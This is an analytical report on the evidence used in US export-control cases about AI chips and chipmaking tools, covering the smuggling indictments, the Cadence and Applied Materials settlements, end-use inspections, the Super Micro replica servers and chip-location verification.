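Prosecutors can also charge the transfers themselves as crimes. Under US law, sending money into the country to promote smuggling counts as money laundering, even if the sender earned the money legally. The Tampa indictment, which alleges more than $3.89 million in transfers from China, includes nine laundering counts against Ho and seven against Raymond. Each laundering count carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for smuggling.

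Payment records are less useful when the money comes from the country where the goods were supposed to be going. According to the indictment, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024, and many of the servers were supposed to be going to Malaysia. An honest exporter's bank statements could look much the same. Investigators would have to find out where the two companies got the money, which probably means getting Malaysian bank records with the help of the Malaysian authorities.

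### Whether the buyer was a real business

Registration papers show who owns a company and when it was founded, and investigators can compare them with what the company did. Janford Realtor never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the Tampa indictment. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* quotes the US attorney, Greg Kehoe, asking what "in heaven's name" a realty company was doing sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", Dennis reported. ALX was a three-person company, according to PC Gamer, and was founded shortly after the chip controls began in October 2022.

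These are good reasons to investigate a company, but they are far from proof. A company can usually trade in goods its name doesn't suggest, and three people can run an honest export business. Even ALX's founding date has an innocent explanation, because the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a boom in demand for AI chips that drew many people into the business.

The evidence against Janford is stronger because prosecutors also describe how it got its orders. Its owners and Chen looked for customers in China who wanted Nvidia GPUs, then placed orders through Janford and another US company, according to the indictment as reported by Fortune (2025). Raymond's Alabama company, Bitworks, bought the hardware lawfully through official channels and sold it to Janford, Tom's Hardware reported. A sale from Alabama to Florida needs no export licence, so the case against Raymond depends on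 whether he knew where the chips were going next. A realty company seeking data-centre chips is an obvious red flag, but a seller who missed it may only have been careless.

Suppliers' own checks can provide more convincing evidence. In January 2024 English sent his supplier more than $20 million as part payment for the 750 servers. In an email about a compliance review that month, he asked the supplier to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The supplier replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale collapsed. A jury has good reason to trust the supplier's email, because the supplier wrote it before any prosecution, when it stood to earn $170 million by keeping quiet.

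Registrations help little against an established business. According to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), Earthmade's website offered a wide range of servers, and the company appeared to resell several Nvidia products. An order for 27 servers would not seem unusual for such a company. Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Chinese IT company, which also had good reason to buy computer equipment.

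### What the defendants knew

Agents searched ALX's office and seized the two owners' phones about a week before the Justice Department announced the arrests. The department said the agents found messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US export laws. If prosecutors' description is accurate, the messages show that the owners knew they were breaking the law, which would be very hard to prove from shipping and bank records.

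The Justice Department has published some of the texts in the Zheng case. The three men had a group chat called "GPU Partnership". In June 2023 Kelly wrote that "they" needed more details about English's company, such as its customers and revenue, and mentioned a rival's website and earnings reports. English replied, "I'm not breaking my back. I fake these weeks ago." The reply suggests he was willing to deceive someone about his business, but it doesn't mention China.

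The next month Zheng sent the group a message about what the chips were worth in China. Prosecutors say it shows that all three men knew where the servers would end up. That inference seems weak, because anyone in the trade might be curious about Chinese prices, and people in a group chat don't necessarily agree with everything they receive.

An exchange from March 2024 is much worse for two of the defendants, Kelly and Zheng. Kelly sent Zheng a draft message for recruiting partners, which said they had customers in China, "a banned country for distribution", and that each order could bring millions of dollars in profit. Zheng told him, in capitals, not to mention China, because it would attract the US government's attention "for embargo[] violation". Both messages are strong evidence of willfulness because they suggest that each man knew the sales were illegal. English took no part in the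 exchange, so the case against him rests more on his certificates and on his request to bring Zheng into the compliance emails.

Zheng added that they were only talking about it and "no one can hold it as evidence[] against us". He was wrong, because US courts generally let prosecutors use a defendant's own messages against him. But judges can exclude records for other reasons, and a judge excluded key evidence in one of the chip prosecutions that EconoTimes reviewed.

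Prosecutors can also use what people say after agents stop a shipment. Yuan allegedly led discussions about what story his company could tell to get detained GPUs released, and joined conversations about giving the authorities false information on the final customer. Someone who had only just found out what he was involved in might do the same in a panic. Prosecutors also allege that Yuan agreed to tell the people inspecting the relabelled GPUs not to say that the goods were going to China, which panic would not explain if he agreed to it before the detention.

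### Who used the chips, and how many there were

Prosecutors have said much less about who ended up using the chips. Hsu's plea agreement describes his customers only as Chinese businesses, according to CyberScoop. The charges against Gong and Yuan mention an unnamed Chinese AI company. Prosecutors have little reason to identify the user, because exporting the chips to China required a licence whoever was going to use them. The user's identity might affect how seriously a judge views the offence, but it is not needed for a conviction.

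Officials' public statements can go beyond the records. Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to "the Chinese government". The recipient of the one shipment that prosecutors described in detail was a "China-based buyer", which could be a state body, a private company or a broker who planned to resell the servers.

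The records are also a poor guide to how many chips got through. Hsu and others exported or tried to export more than 7,000 chips, according to court documents obtained by CyberScoop. The $160 million total works out at a believable price of roughly $23,000 per chip, but it includes attempted exports, and agents seized more than $50 million of GPUs during the wider operation. In the Tampa case, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China, according to the indictment, while agents stopped ten supercomputers containing H100s and a separate batch of 50 H200s. Tom's Hardware gave $3.89 million as the value of the whole operation, but the Justice Department used that figure for the money that came from China. The 27 servers in the Lui case account for about 2.5 per cent of the alleged $300 million, and prosecutors will need other records to prove the rest.

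Dennis adds up four prosecutions and gets roughly $974 million, more than half of it from the case over Super Micro's servers, but acknowledges that the figures measure slightly different things. They include goods that arrived, goods that agents intercepted and money that changed hands. The total is therefore not an estimate of how much hardware reached China, even through the people charged.

### Why careless smugglers dominate the cases

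The smugglers who end up in court are probably more careless than the rest, because investigators often find a scheme when one record doesn't fit the others. If the allegations are true, English brought Zheng, who was from a Chinese company, into a compliance review of a supposedly Thai order. A more careful buyer would have kept Zheng out of the emails, bought through an established reseller, arranged for the money to come from Thailand and discussed China only in person. Prosecutors would then have had very little of the evidence described here.

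Lui's alleged scheme was closer to that model, with a real computer business in California and payments from Malaysia. Agents arrested him about two years after the last payments that prosecutors have described. The government says ALX was still exporting in July 2025, and agents arrested its owners within weeks. The difference is what one would expect if careful smugglers last longer, but two cases are too few to show that they do.

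Prosecutors add to the bias because they have to prove willfulness. They will prefer cases with explicit messages and may leave the rest to BIS as civil matters. The number of incriminating texts in criminal cases is therefore a poor guide to how often smugglers write such things down. The bias could still be modest. Smugglers who think they are unlikely to be caught have little reason to be careful, so the careless ones may be fairly typical.

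We also learn more from these cases about the American end of the trade than the Asian end, because US agents can most easily arrest people who live in the United States or travel there. Agents arrested Yuan, a Canadian resident, in Virginia, and Zheng, a Hong Kong resident, first appeared in court in California. Gong and Yuan allegedly worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company, but the Justice Department did not name those employees when it announced the charges.

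## Company records in cases about chipmaking tools and design software

Unlike the shell companies that chip smugglers can use, the firms that make chipmaking tools and design software have compliance departments, customer databases and years of email. When BIS investigates one of these firms, it can usually learn from the company's own files what was shipped and when. It is harder to establish who the customer really was, whether US rules covered the item, and what the staff knew. The main question in the case against Cadence was who the customer was, while in the case against Applied Materials it was whether US rules covered the item.

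### Cadence and its customer in Changsha

Cadence, a Californian company, sells electronic design automation, the software and hardware that engineers use to lay out a chip and test the design before a factory makes it. In February 2015, BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology, which is under military control, on the Entity List. The university had used American processors in its TianHe supercomputers, which US officials believed were helping nuclear weapons work. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025), Cadence's Chinese subsidiary then made 56 sales and loans, worth $45.3 million, to Central South CAD Center, an alias for the university.

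BIS charged all 56 as knowing violations, so it needed evidence that Cadence was at least aware of a high probability that CSCC was the university. It found that evidence in the routine files of several departments:

- The customer database put CSCC at 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, which does not exist. The university has a 54 Deya Road on its campus.
- In 2014 a salesperson asked for letters inviting "seven guys" from CSCC to a training course in France. Staff addressed the letters to the university's School of Computer and wrote that the university would pay. They used the same wording for other CSCC visitors in 2016 and 2017, after the listing.
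- A sales representative who hosted meals in Changsha in 2017 named CSCC as the customer on the expense report, and also named the university, twice.
- Technicians installed Cadence equipment on the campus. One described the site as a "military based campus".
- In April 2020 a credit manager wrote that there was "literally nothing" about CSCC in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. Cadence went on to export another $15.6 million of goods to it.

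Some of these facts have innocent explanations on their own. A separate design centre could rent rooms on a campus, and its engineers could also hold university posts. The facts are much harder to explain together, but perhaps few people at Cadence saw them all, since the company had one export control officer until 2019.

An email from August 2016 seems to me more damaging than the false address. In it, the vice president for the Asia Pacific region told a colleague that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputer. BIS had named TianHe in its published reasons for listing the university, so anyone who compared the two would have seen the problem. The vice president later approved two of the sales.

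Prosecutors also had to show willfulness, and they used signs of concealment as evidence. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) records that the export control officer told staff about the listing on the day it took effect. Three months later, the head of sales in China advised colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016, an account executive told a university professor that future projects could continue under the CSCC name or any other. In 2019, a sales director had a weekly report reissued without its reference to the Chinese army.

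Some of this concealment was meant to deceive Cadence's own compliance staff, but that was no defence for the company, because it accepted responsibility for its employees' actions. The defence would have been even weaker for the events of late 2020, because by September the compliance staff had found the university email addresses and the campus installations. Cadence dropped CSCC as a customer, but then let it transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that was not yet on the Entity List. Cadence checked that Phytium was a separate legal company and got written assurances from it. But an employee described CSCC and Phytium as "the same customer", and US rules forbid anyone to transfer goods they know were exported unlawfully.

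BIS repeatedly referred to what Cadence had "reason to know". Michael Huneke, the lawyer who traced the history of the knowledge standard, called this wording "by far, the most important takeaway" in Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence's $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks*. The wording shows exporters how BIS intends to use the standard. It is less useful as a precedent because Cadence admitted in the plea agreement to actual knowledge of the same sales, so the case gives little guidance on how weak a suspicion can be and still meet the standard.

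BIS set its penalty at $95.3 million, and the criminal fine and forfeiture came to $117.8 million. Each agency gave credit for money paid to the other, so the company owed about $140.6 million in total.

### Applied Materials and the Korean assembly line

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how the silicon conducts electricity. The Chinese foundry SMIC was a large customer, and most of the Applied tools it bought between 2016 and 2020 needed no licence. On 25 September 2020 BIS sent Applied an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for many sales to SMIC, and in December it added SMIC to the Entity List.

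Applied had been building the main modules of these machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipping them straight to China. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes how the company replaced that route with a "dual-build" process. When SMIC placed an order, workers in Gloucester partly built the modules and sent them, with the remaining parts, to an Applied subsidiary in South Korea, which finished and tested them before sending them to SMIC. The company made 54 such shipments between March 2021 and June 2022 and attempted two more. Together they were worth $126 million, and none had a licence.

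The emails leave little doubt about the purpose. Applied's trade compliance group had begun planning the process in spring 2020, in case the government restricted customers such as SMIC. The day after the BIS letter, a managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. Applied also sought licences to ship from Gloucester, but managers feared SMIC would turn to foreign competitors while it waited. They estimated that $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales was at risk. SMIC said a shortage of implanters was delaying the expansion of one of its Beijing factories.

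Applied's compliance software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC. To release one, staff used a checklist to determine, in effect, whether the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product. If the shipment passed, they overrode the block by hand.

BIS said Applied had acted on a "misunderstanding" of the rules, and it charged the 54 shipments under a provision that requires no knowledge. It did not conclude from the emails and the checklist that the people who wrote them knew they were taking a legal risk. The records are at least consistent with a misunderstanding. The compliance group accepted that it could not send controlled American parts to SMIC through another country, so it seems to have believed that the Korean work made a legal difference. The checklist also supports this reading, because people don't usually design a form for something they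 think is illegal.

Still, Applied kept supplying implanters to every other customer from Gloucester. A company that sets up a separate production route for one restricted customer has good reason to ask the regulator whether the route is lawful. The emails prove that Applied wanted to keep selling to SMIC without waiting for licences, but not that the company knew it needed them.

### Whether assembly abroad takes a tool outside US control

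Applied took its test from customs law, under which a product substantially transformed in a country can count as a product of that country. BIS replied that the phrase "substantial transformation" appears nowhere in the EAR. US-origin items remain subject to the EAR abroad, but under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made item containing American parts is in most cases subject to the EAR only if controlled American content exceeds 25 per cent of its value. Applied believed that its equipment was foreign-made and fell outside US control under that rule. BIS said the rule did not apply because the equipment was still American when it left Korea.

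BIS gave three main reasons. Production had begun in Massachusetts, in response to an order from SMIC. Almost all the remaining parts, including the foreign ones, had also gone to Korea from Gloucester. And the work in Korea was further assembly and testing, which did not create a new product. Applied's compliance group had relied heavily on the hours of labour in Korea, but BIS said labour was irrelevant to the item's origin and to the 25 per cent calculation.

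On these facts BIS has the better argument. One type of module sat in storage in Korea and went on to China unaltered, and it is hard to see how that could have made it Korean. The general rule is less clear. BIS said assembly abroad does not make an item foreign when it involves "little or no" foreign content sent from outside the United States, but it did not say how much local content would be enough. Applied would have had a much stronger case if the Korean plant had bought the frames, pumps and electronics from local suppliers and added them to a few American modules.

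BIS also accepted that US export controls did not cover two large components, the outer enclosure and the unit that feeds wafers into the machine. Applied made them in Asia and shipped them to SMIC from Singapore. A toolmaker can therefore legally supply part of a machine to a listed company without a licence, which gives it an incentive to make more of the machine abroad.

### Cases with little evidence of knowledge

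BIS's case against Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, a Californian maker of power chips, shows that BIS may need little evidence to charge a company with knowing violations. In 2019 the company sent about 1,650 sample parts and accessories from the United States to its Chinese offices for Huawei, which BIS had just listed. BIS's *Order Relating to Alpha and Omega Semiconductor Incorporated* (2025) treats the first four shipments simply as unlicensed exports. On 16 June the company's outside lawyers advised that it could not supply Huawei with anything shipped from the United States, even if the product was foreign-made. The company did not pass this advice on to its staff, and BIS charged the next 11 shipments as knowing violations.

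The company knew more in July than in May, though the employees who packed the samples may not have. Legal advice is normally confidential, so the company presumably gave it to BIS voluntarily, perhaps to show that it had tried to comply. The company paid $4.25 million. In its announcement, Alpha & Omega Semiconductor (2025) stressed that an investigation of more than five years had produced no criminal charges.

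Coastal PVA Technology, a small California firm, sold SMIC subsidiaries about $400,000 of wafer-cleaning brushes. Akin Gump's *New Updates for 15-Apr-2026* (2026) lists 18 violations, all under the provision that doesn't require proof of knowledge. According to the research company Kharon (2026), a senior executive told BIS, when it inquired, that Coastal hadn't known the sales were prohibited. BIS set a penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the goods, but suspended it for a year because Coastal had little ability to pay, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026).

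### How investigators get the records

Voluntary disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation in return for a lower penalty, is the source of evidence that takes BIS the least work, because the company's lawyers identify the shipments and explain what went wrong. Exyte, a German engineering company, disclosed that distributors for its Chinese subsidiary had supplied SMIC with goods subject to the EAR. It paid $1.5 million on transactions of about $2.8 million, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. That is about half the value of the goods, while Applied paid twice the value. Disclosures are limited as evidence because the company decides how far to look and how to describe what it finds.

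Cadence found its problem through an internal review in mid-2020 but did not report it to prosecutors in time to earn credit. BIS sent a subpoena in February 2021, and a grand jury sent another in November 2023. The company then investigated itself, arranged interviews and pointed out important documents, including damaging ones. Prosecutors took 20 per cent off the maximum fine because the company had cooperated and improved its compliance programme.

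Prosecutors did not give Cadence full credit for cooperating because it had not done enough to obtain some employees' communications or to arrange interviews with some staff in China. The records it handed over came from outside China, perhaps partly because Chinese law restricts companies from giving foreign authorities data stored in the country. US investigators can therefore expect a fuller record of what headquarters knew than of what the Chinese sales office said to its customers.

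Settlements also produce evidence for later cases. Cadence and Applied must each complete two audits of their export compliance and give BIS the results, with documents on any violations the auditors find.

### What a settlement proves

Regulators sometimes let a company settle without admitting anything, but Cadence, Alpha and Omega, and Applied all admitted the conduct that BIS alleged. Cadence admitted that it had willfully broken the law. Alpha and Omega admitted 11 violations that it knew of or had reason to know of. Applied admitted shipping the equipment without licences and getting the law wrong. BIS did not claim that Applied broke the law deliberately, so the case is not proof of a deliberate breach.

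These admissions are good evidence of the shipments, because a company has its own invoices and little reason to confess to sales it never made. Some details are less well supported. Alpha and Omega told BIS only that it "believes" its Chinese staff passed the samples to Huawei. Cadence made 56 unlawful exports according to the plea agreement, but at least 59 according to the case summary in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

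A company's admission is weaker evidence of what individual employees thought, because the company makes it on their behalf. The Cadence plea identifies the four employees whose conduct is central to it only by number, and none of them signed it. If prosecutors charged one of them, they would have to use the underlying emails to prove what that person knew.

Companies also have reasons to settle that have little to do with the strength of the evidence. Applied's penalty was about 1 per cent of its revenue in 2022. A ban on handling US-controlled exports could have done far more damage, because the company earned about 90 per cent of its revenue abroad. BIS imposed a three-year ban but suspended it on condition that Applied pays the penalty and completes the audits. Applied also depends on BIS for licences and has applied for more than 1,100. It told Supply Chain Dive that settling was in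 the best interest of the company and its shareholders.

It is unclear why Applied paid the legal maximum, since most settlements are for less, often much less, according to Mondaq. The company may have accepted the full amount in return for the word "misunderstanding", which could help it with customers and in any other proceedings, but this is a guess. Applied has said that the Justice Department and the US securities regulator closed their own investigations without taking action, according to Particle News.

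Once a company settles, a judge has little chance to test the allegations. Applied gave up its right to a hearing and to judicial review, so no court ruled on the Korean assembly question. BIS's answer binds Applied and serves as a warning to other toolmakers, but they could still contest it. A judge must decide whether to accept a guilty plea, but Cadence agreed not to contradict the statement of facts or argue on appeal that the facts were too weak to support its plea, so its later silence about them is not further evidence that they are true.

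## Inspecting and locating chips after delivery

Invoices, emails and company databases show where people planned to send chips. To find out where the chips are now, someone has to visit them or get a signal from them. BIS relies mainly on visits. The Super Micro case is the hardest known test of that method. Prosecutors say the defendants sent the real servers to China and filled a warehouse with replicas for inspectors to count.

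### What happens in an end-use check

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, an official visits the buyer before BIS decides whether to license the export. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after the goods have shipped to see whether they arrived and who is using them. The hypothetical data centre in Johor, with its 60 servers, would get a post-shipment verification.

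BIS first has to choose which sales to inspect. Exporters file the details of most shipments electronically before the goods leave, and BIS can search the filings for warning signs, such as a very large order from a new company.

US officials have no power to enter a building in Malaysia, so to inspect chips there they need the buyer's permission and the host government's cooperation. In China, the Commerce Ministry must agree to each visit and sends its own officials along.

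The inspectors also need a list of the chips that should be there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that the company supply its serial numbers, a map of its server racks, its delivery records and the names of the people who will escort the visitors. BIS can't rely on its own files because they show what sellers have shipped to a buyer over the years, which may differ from what the buyer has today. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, though BIS does require them from data centres in a special programme that approves operators in advance.

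At the site, the inspectors count the servers and compare the serial numbers on a random sample with the list. If all 60 are there, the check supports the buyer's account for that day, though the buyer could move them a week later. If some are missing, BIS still doesn't know where they went. Inspectors who visit the declared address also won't find smuggled chips in an undeclared data centre.

### How many checks BIS can make

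BIS has few people to do this work. A bill summary on congress.wiki (2025) counts 11 export control officers abroad in 2025 and says BIS had run checks in 60 countries. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, BIS's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise the number of officers from 25 to more than 65. The 25 may include funded posts that BIS hasn't filled, so the increase since 2025 could be smaller than it looks.

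Other US officials do some of the checks. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at how BIS monitors firearms exports and found that International Trade Administration staff were making end-use checks without guidance from BIS. The International Trade Administration mainly promotes American exports, and GAO was concerned about whether its staff were qualified and impartial. Checking AI servers takes more technical knowledge than checking firearms.

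Checks in China are even rarer relative to trade. Officers do post-shipment verifications on less than 1 per cent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year, according to an audit by the Commerce Department's internal watchdog (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). The figure covers all goods, and BIS chooses what to check, so the share for licensed AI chips could be higher.

Chinese officials can also delay a visit until it is useless. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to put a company on the Unverified List if a check hasn't happened within 60 days of the request, with the option of moving it to the Entity List after another 60 days. Kurland (2024), then a senior BIS enforcement official, told a Senate committee that BIS had put 31 parties in China on the Unverified List in 2023 for failing to schedule timely checks. The policy puts pressure on Beijing through Chinese companies,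 but a listing for a delayed check is not evidence that the goods were missing.

Checks in Southeast Asia matter more for detecting smuggling, because BIS's files list the intermediary in Malaysia or Thailand as the chips' destination, not the Chinese company that holds them illegally. The Super Micro inspections took place in that region.

### The replica servers in the Super Micro case

The March 2026 indictment charged three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is at large. The account below is the prosecutors' and comes mostly from the announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring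 To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States, then shipped to Company-1 through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. According to the indictment, the defendants and Company-1's executives gave Super Micro false documents naming Company-1 as the end user, and discussed quantities and Chinese delivery addresses on encrypted messaging apps.

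Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, a total that news reports often mistake for the value of the smuggled goods. The firmest figure for diversion is at least $510 million, for servers that prosecutors say went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

Super Micro's own compliance team audited Company-1 in August 2025, about three months later. EconoTimes reported that the team recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China. One auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in the region.

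Even a genuine count of 2,107 servers would have left most of the purchases unexplained. The purchases totaled $2.5 billion, which would be nearly $1.2 million per server. The servers in the Lui case cost about $280,000 each, and at that price Company-1 would have bought almost 9,000. The newest models cost more, and the auditors may have meant to check only one batch. Still, an auditor with the sales ledger should have asked where the other servers were.

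On December 19, 2025, the US Commerce Department sent an officer to do its own inspection. The day before, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking some of the same replicas. They used a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, then put the replicas back in Super Micro boxes. During the inspection, prosecutors say, Sun pretended to be an assistant at the law firm representing the buyer and gave the officer false answers.

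Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which may be the date of a later filing. He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the three in the March indictment. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, has ended its relationship with all three men.

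Sun's plea establishes his guilt but not Liaw's or Chang's. Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is set for September 2027, four months after Liaw is next due in court. Liaw's lawyers can therefore argue that Sun has a strong incentive to say what prosecutors want to hear. The footage isn't open to that objection, but the announcement identifies only Sun and the other broker in it. To connect Liaw to the replicas, prosecutors will need messages or witnesses.

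The inspections failed to show where the servers were, at least in August, but they gave prosecutors unusually good evidence of intent. Putting real serial numbers on fake servers the day before a government visit is much harder to explain innocently than keeping quiet, which a broker may be able to attribute to misunderstanding the rules.

### Authenticating each machine

The August count went wrong because a serial-number sticker identifies a server only while it stays on that server. The auditors needed to show that the warehouse held the servers Super Micro had sold, but they could show only that it held 2,107 objects shaped like servers, with plausible labels. A count proves that servers are present only if the inspector authenticates each one, or at least a random sample.

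Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check the identity of the people who meet them, look for signs of tampering on labels, and make sure that the equipment works. For stronger proof, they suggest a cryptographic test. A modern AI chip contains a unique secret key. The inspector switches on the server and sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. An empty metal case would fail this test, but the inspector also has to be sure that the signature comes from the machine in the room and not from a real chip somewhere else.

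Testing 2,107 servers this way would take days. Testing a random sample is faster and good at catching wholesale fraud, but it can easily miss a buyer who has sold only a few machines. If a fraction *f* of the servers are fake and the inspector tests *n* of them at random, the chance of missing every fake is roughly (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If all of them are fake, the first test reveals it. If a tenth are fake, 30 tests miss every fake only about 4 per cent of the time. But if one in a hundred is fake, 30 tests miss every fake about 74 per cent of the time, and at $280,000 each, the 21 missing servers would be worth almost $6 million.

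These tests are easiest in a working data centre. Company-1 said its servers were in storage, so an inspector would have had to unpack some and find enough power to run them. Storage on that scale was itself suspicious, because AI servers lose value quickly and companies don't usually spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them and then leave them unused.

Measuring a site's electricity use is a cheap way to cross-check a claim that servers are running there. Two thousand servers of this type can draw around 20 megawatts at full load, far more than a warehouse or an office uses. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready to use for coarse detection, but adds that it can't distinguish AI work from other heavy computing and that no published study has measured its false alarm rate.

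### Trackers, cameras and recalls

A tracker can follow a shipment in transit, when no inspector is present. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they considered likely to be diverted. Its unnamed sources said some trackers were hidden in the packaging and others inside the servers.

A tracker signal from Shenzhen is excellent evidence of a shipment's true destination, but it doesn't show who in the supply chain knew. A tracker in the packaging stops being useful once someone changes the box, as the logistics firm allegedly did with the Super Micro servers. If the tracker then stays in a Malaysian warehouse, it may even seem to confirm the false story that the shipment stayed there. And because agents use trackers on shipments they already suspect, the results can't show how common smuggling is.

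Video inspections cost less than sending an officer abroad. The auditor watches a live feed, tells staff which rack to open and asks them to do something unscripted, such as holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate these inspections as moderately effective and warn that someone could use AI to generate a false feed in real time. They suggest, among other defences, cameras that sign their own footage. The signature would show which camera recorded the footage, but replicas would look as convincing on video as they did in person.

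They also propose that BIS recall chips at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a US embassy or consulate, where staff would authenticate it and return it. The short deadline would give the owner little time to bring a chip back from China. The burden on honest owners would be small. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, staff already replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. But BIS would need a register of who owns which chip, which it doesn't have. A missed deadline would also be weak evidence of evasion, since a courier can lose a parcel.

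### What a signal delay can prove

Inspectors can check a running chip's location without visiting it. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sent its signal, the round trip covered at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The limit in kilometres is 100 times the round-trip time in milliseconds. The real distance is nearly always shorter, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay.

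For a landmark server in Singapore, the arithmetic works out like this:

| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be | What that means for China |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | The chip is in or near Singapore |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | It is not in mainland China or Hong Kong |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | It is not in Beijing or Shanghai, but could be in Shenzhen |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | It could be in Beijing, Shanghai or Shenzhen |

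A fast reply can rule out China as the chip's location. This is strong evidence because it relies on physics rather than the owner's word. Even if the signal travelled by radio at the full speed of light, a 10-millisecond reply would put the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, well short of the Chinese mainland.

A slow reply does not show that the chip is in China. A chip in Johor on a congested network could take 50 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, just as a chip in Beijing could. The results are also less useful near the border. Shenzhen is less than 900 km from Hanoi, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi could come from either city. More landmark servers can narrow the possible area, because the chip has to lie inside every server's circle.

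A missing reply is the hardest result to interpret, because the chip may be broken, in a box, behind a strict firewall or in China. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method can't locate chips during shipping and storage, which is when prosecutors say the diversion happened in the Super Micro case. A location check might still have helped, because by August 2025 it would have looked odd that more than 2,000 servers had never reported a location.

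They also describe ways to defeat the method. An owner can add delay to hide a chip's position, or use unusually fast connections to make it seem closer than it is. Fast connections work best against software that estimates distance from typical internet speeds. They can't carry a signal faster than light, so BIS would do better to use the reply time to set a maximum distance than to estimate a position. It would be more serious if an adversary took control of a landmark server or copied a chip's key, because the measurements themselves would then be false.

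Even a perfect location check can't show BIS who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia would send the same replies whether it belonged to an honest Malaysian company or to a Chinese company's unlicensed subsidiary.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

The technology is cheap by the industry's standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. Researchers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own version, which would time chips' replies to Nvidia's servers. The company planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips, as part of optional software that data-centre owners use to monitor their equipment.

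Because the software is optional, it will do more to clear honest owners than to catch smugglers. Smugglers won't install it, and many legitimate customers won't either, so its absence isn't suspicious.

Congress may require some form of chip tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, in March 2026. Negotiators have since put language from it into the annual defence bill, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on the bill within days. It attributed the new momentum partly to a controversy over Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive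 of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips.

The March version doesn't require signal timing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company attestations among the permitted methods, and the Commerce Department would choose. If the department chose attestations, companies would have to sign another form, and prosecutors have already found false signed forms in the chip trade.

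*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a reader who disclaims any legal experience, rightly criticizes that version of the bill for requiring "periodic" inspections but not random or short-notice ones. The Super Micro footage supports the point, since Sun allegedly had time to change the stickers the day before. Short notice alone would not have been enough, though, because the replicas had existed since August.

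The second criticism concerns the deadlines. The committee gave the Commerce Department a year to require tracking of newly exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. If the bill became law in December 2026 with that deadline, the requirement might not start until December 2027, and it would not cover chips already exported. But negotiators softened at least one other chip measure in the defence bill, according to a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, so the March wording may not have survived.

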